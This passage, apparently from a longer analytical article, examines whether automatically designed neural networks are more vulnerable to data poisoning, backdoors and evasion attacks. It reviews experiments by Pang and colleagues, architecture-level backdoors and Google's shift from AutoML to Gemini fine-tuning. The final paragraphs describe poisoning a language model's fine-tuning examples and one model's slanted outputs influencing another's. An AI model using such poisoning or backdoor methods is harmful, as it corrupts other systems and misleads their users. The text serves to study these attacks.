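Searching for a network design is a bilevel problem like the poisoner's, because testing a design properly means training a network with it. DARTS looks one training step ahead instead of waiting for training to finish, which is much the same shortcut as MetaPoison's. Pang and colleagues argue that evaluating networks before they have finished learning favours designs that learn fast at the start.

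The poisoning experiment gave random wrong labels to up to 40% of the training images and measured the drop in overall accuracy. Accuracy fell further for the automatically designed networks, and the gap widened as the share of wrong labels grew. On CIFAR-100, with 20% of the labels changed, these networks lost about 4 percentage points more than the others.

That is very different from a targeted clean-label attack. The labels were wrong, nobody optimised the images, the share of poisons was up to 40%, compared with the usual 1%, and the harm was spread over all test images. A network that readily learns wrong labels could still resist 500 subtly altered, correctly labelled images of dogs.

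Pang and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. The loss of an automatically designed network tends to change more smoothly as the weights change, and its gradient varies less from one image to another. They connect these properties to poisoning through a bound on how far training ends from the best possible fit:

expected excess loss ≤ (D² + σ² Σ αₜ²) / Σ (2αₜ − L αₜ²)

D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, σ² is the variance of the gradient, αₜ is the learning rate at step t, and L measures how sharply the gradient can change. For example, with D = 1, L = 1 and 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the bound is 11/190, or 0.058, when σ² is 1, and 1.1/190, or 0.006, when σ² is 0.01. A network with a smaller σ² or L can therefore have a tighter guarantee of fitting its training data, including any wrong labels.

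The argument is suggestive at best. A bound like this holds only for a loss with a single valley, which deep networks don't have. A smaller upper bound on the excess loss also doesn't prove that the loss itself is lower. The gradient variance of the automatically designed networks was more than a hundred times smaller before training, but it grew during training.

Smoothness might also help a targeted attacker. The adversarial descent argument for gradient matching requires small training steps, and a smoother adversarial loss makes that condition easier to meet. Pang and colleagues didn't test gradient matching, so this is a conjecture.

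Ranking architectures by a single vulnerability can mislead. Pang and colleagues tried to make DARTS safer by making the cell deeper and replacing its skip connections with convolutions. The success rate of a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.9% to 84.2%, and that of evasion attacks aiming for the least likely label fell from 86.7% to 65.6%. But random wrong labels did more damage than before. Pang and colleagues suggest that the deeper network was harder to fit to the clean images as well as the poisoned ones.

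They also report that automatically designed networks have similar weaknesses. In an evasion test with 1,000 images, more than 300 fooled seven of the ten automatically designed networks, while fewer than ten fooled all seven hand-designed ones. Much of this difference could come from group size and individual success rates, rather than from the same images being vulnerable across architectures. If an attack works on each of ten networks 75% of the time, independently, exactly seven of them will fail on about 250 images in 1,000. If it works on each of seven networks 40% of the time, all seven will fail on about two. The counts would show a shared weakness only if they were well above what the individual success rates predict.

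Architecture search creates a separate risk if an attacker controls the search. *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022) describes how to search for architectures with a weakness the attacker can later exploit. The backdoor is in the architecture rather than the trained weights, so cleaning the training data wouldn't remove it.

### What replaced the service

Nobody can repeat the two Google tests on the original service, because Google Cloud deprecated it in January 2023 and shut it down on 31 July 2024. Google directed customers to a newer platform, Vertex AI. Campus Technology's *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) reports that Google turned Vertex AI into the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in 2026.

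The new platform still offers AutoML for images. In Google Cloud's *Train an image classification model*, the customer picks a data set, selects AutoML, names the model and starts training, and can choose how to divide the images. The programming interface gives a little more control. Google Cloud's *AutoMlImageClassification* lists the same ranges for the training limit as before and a switch that turns off early stopping. It describes a new model as trained from scratch unless the customer names an earlier one to build on. "From scratch" could mean random starting weights, or only that the model doesn't build on one of the customer's own.

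A researcher could therefore run a similar test today, though the networks behind the service may have changed. With one mobile model for each of 100 random CIFAR-10 targets, the minimum limits would total 100 node hours. If the attack succeeded 20% of the time, the standard error would be 4 percentage points. Training a few models on clean data would supply the missing baseline. Results from Google wouldn't necessarily apply to Microsoft's or IBM's services, which may use different networks and prepare the images differently.

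Google closed AutoML for text and video in mid-2025 and directed customers to its Gemini models instead. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash on a customer's own examples became generally available on 20 November 2026.

An attacker who poisons those examples again doesn't know the network's design, but this network has already been extensively pretrained and may produce text instead of choosing one of ten labels. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, slanted answers written by one company's language model influenced another company's model. These experiments are more relevant to such a service than the tests with birds and an otter.
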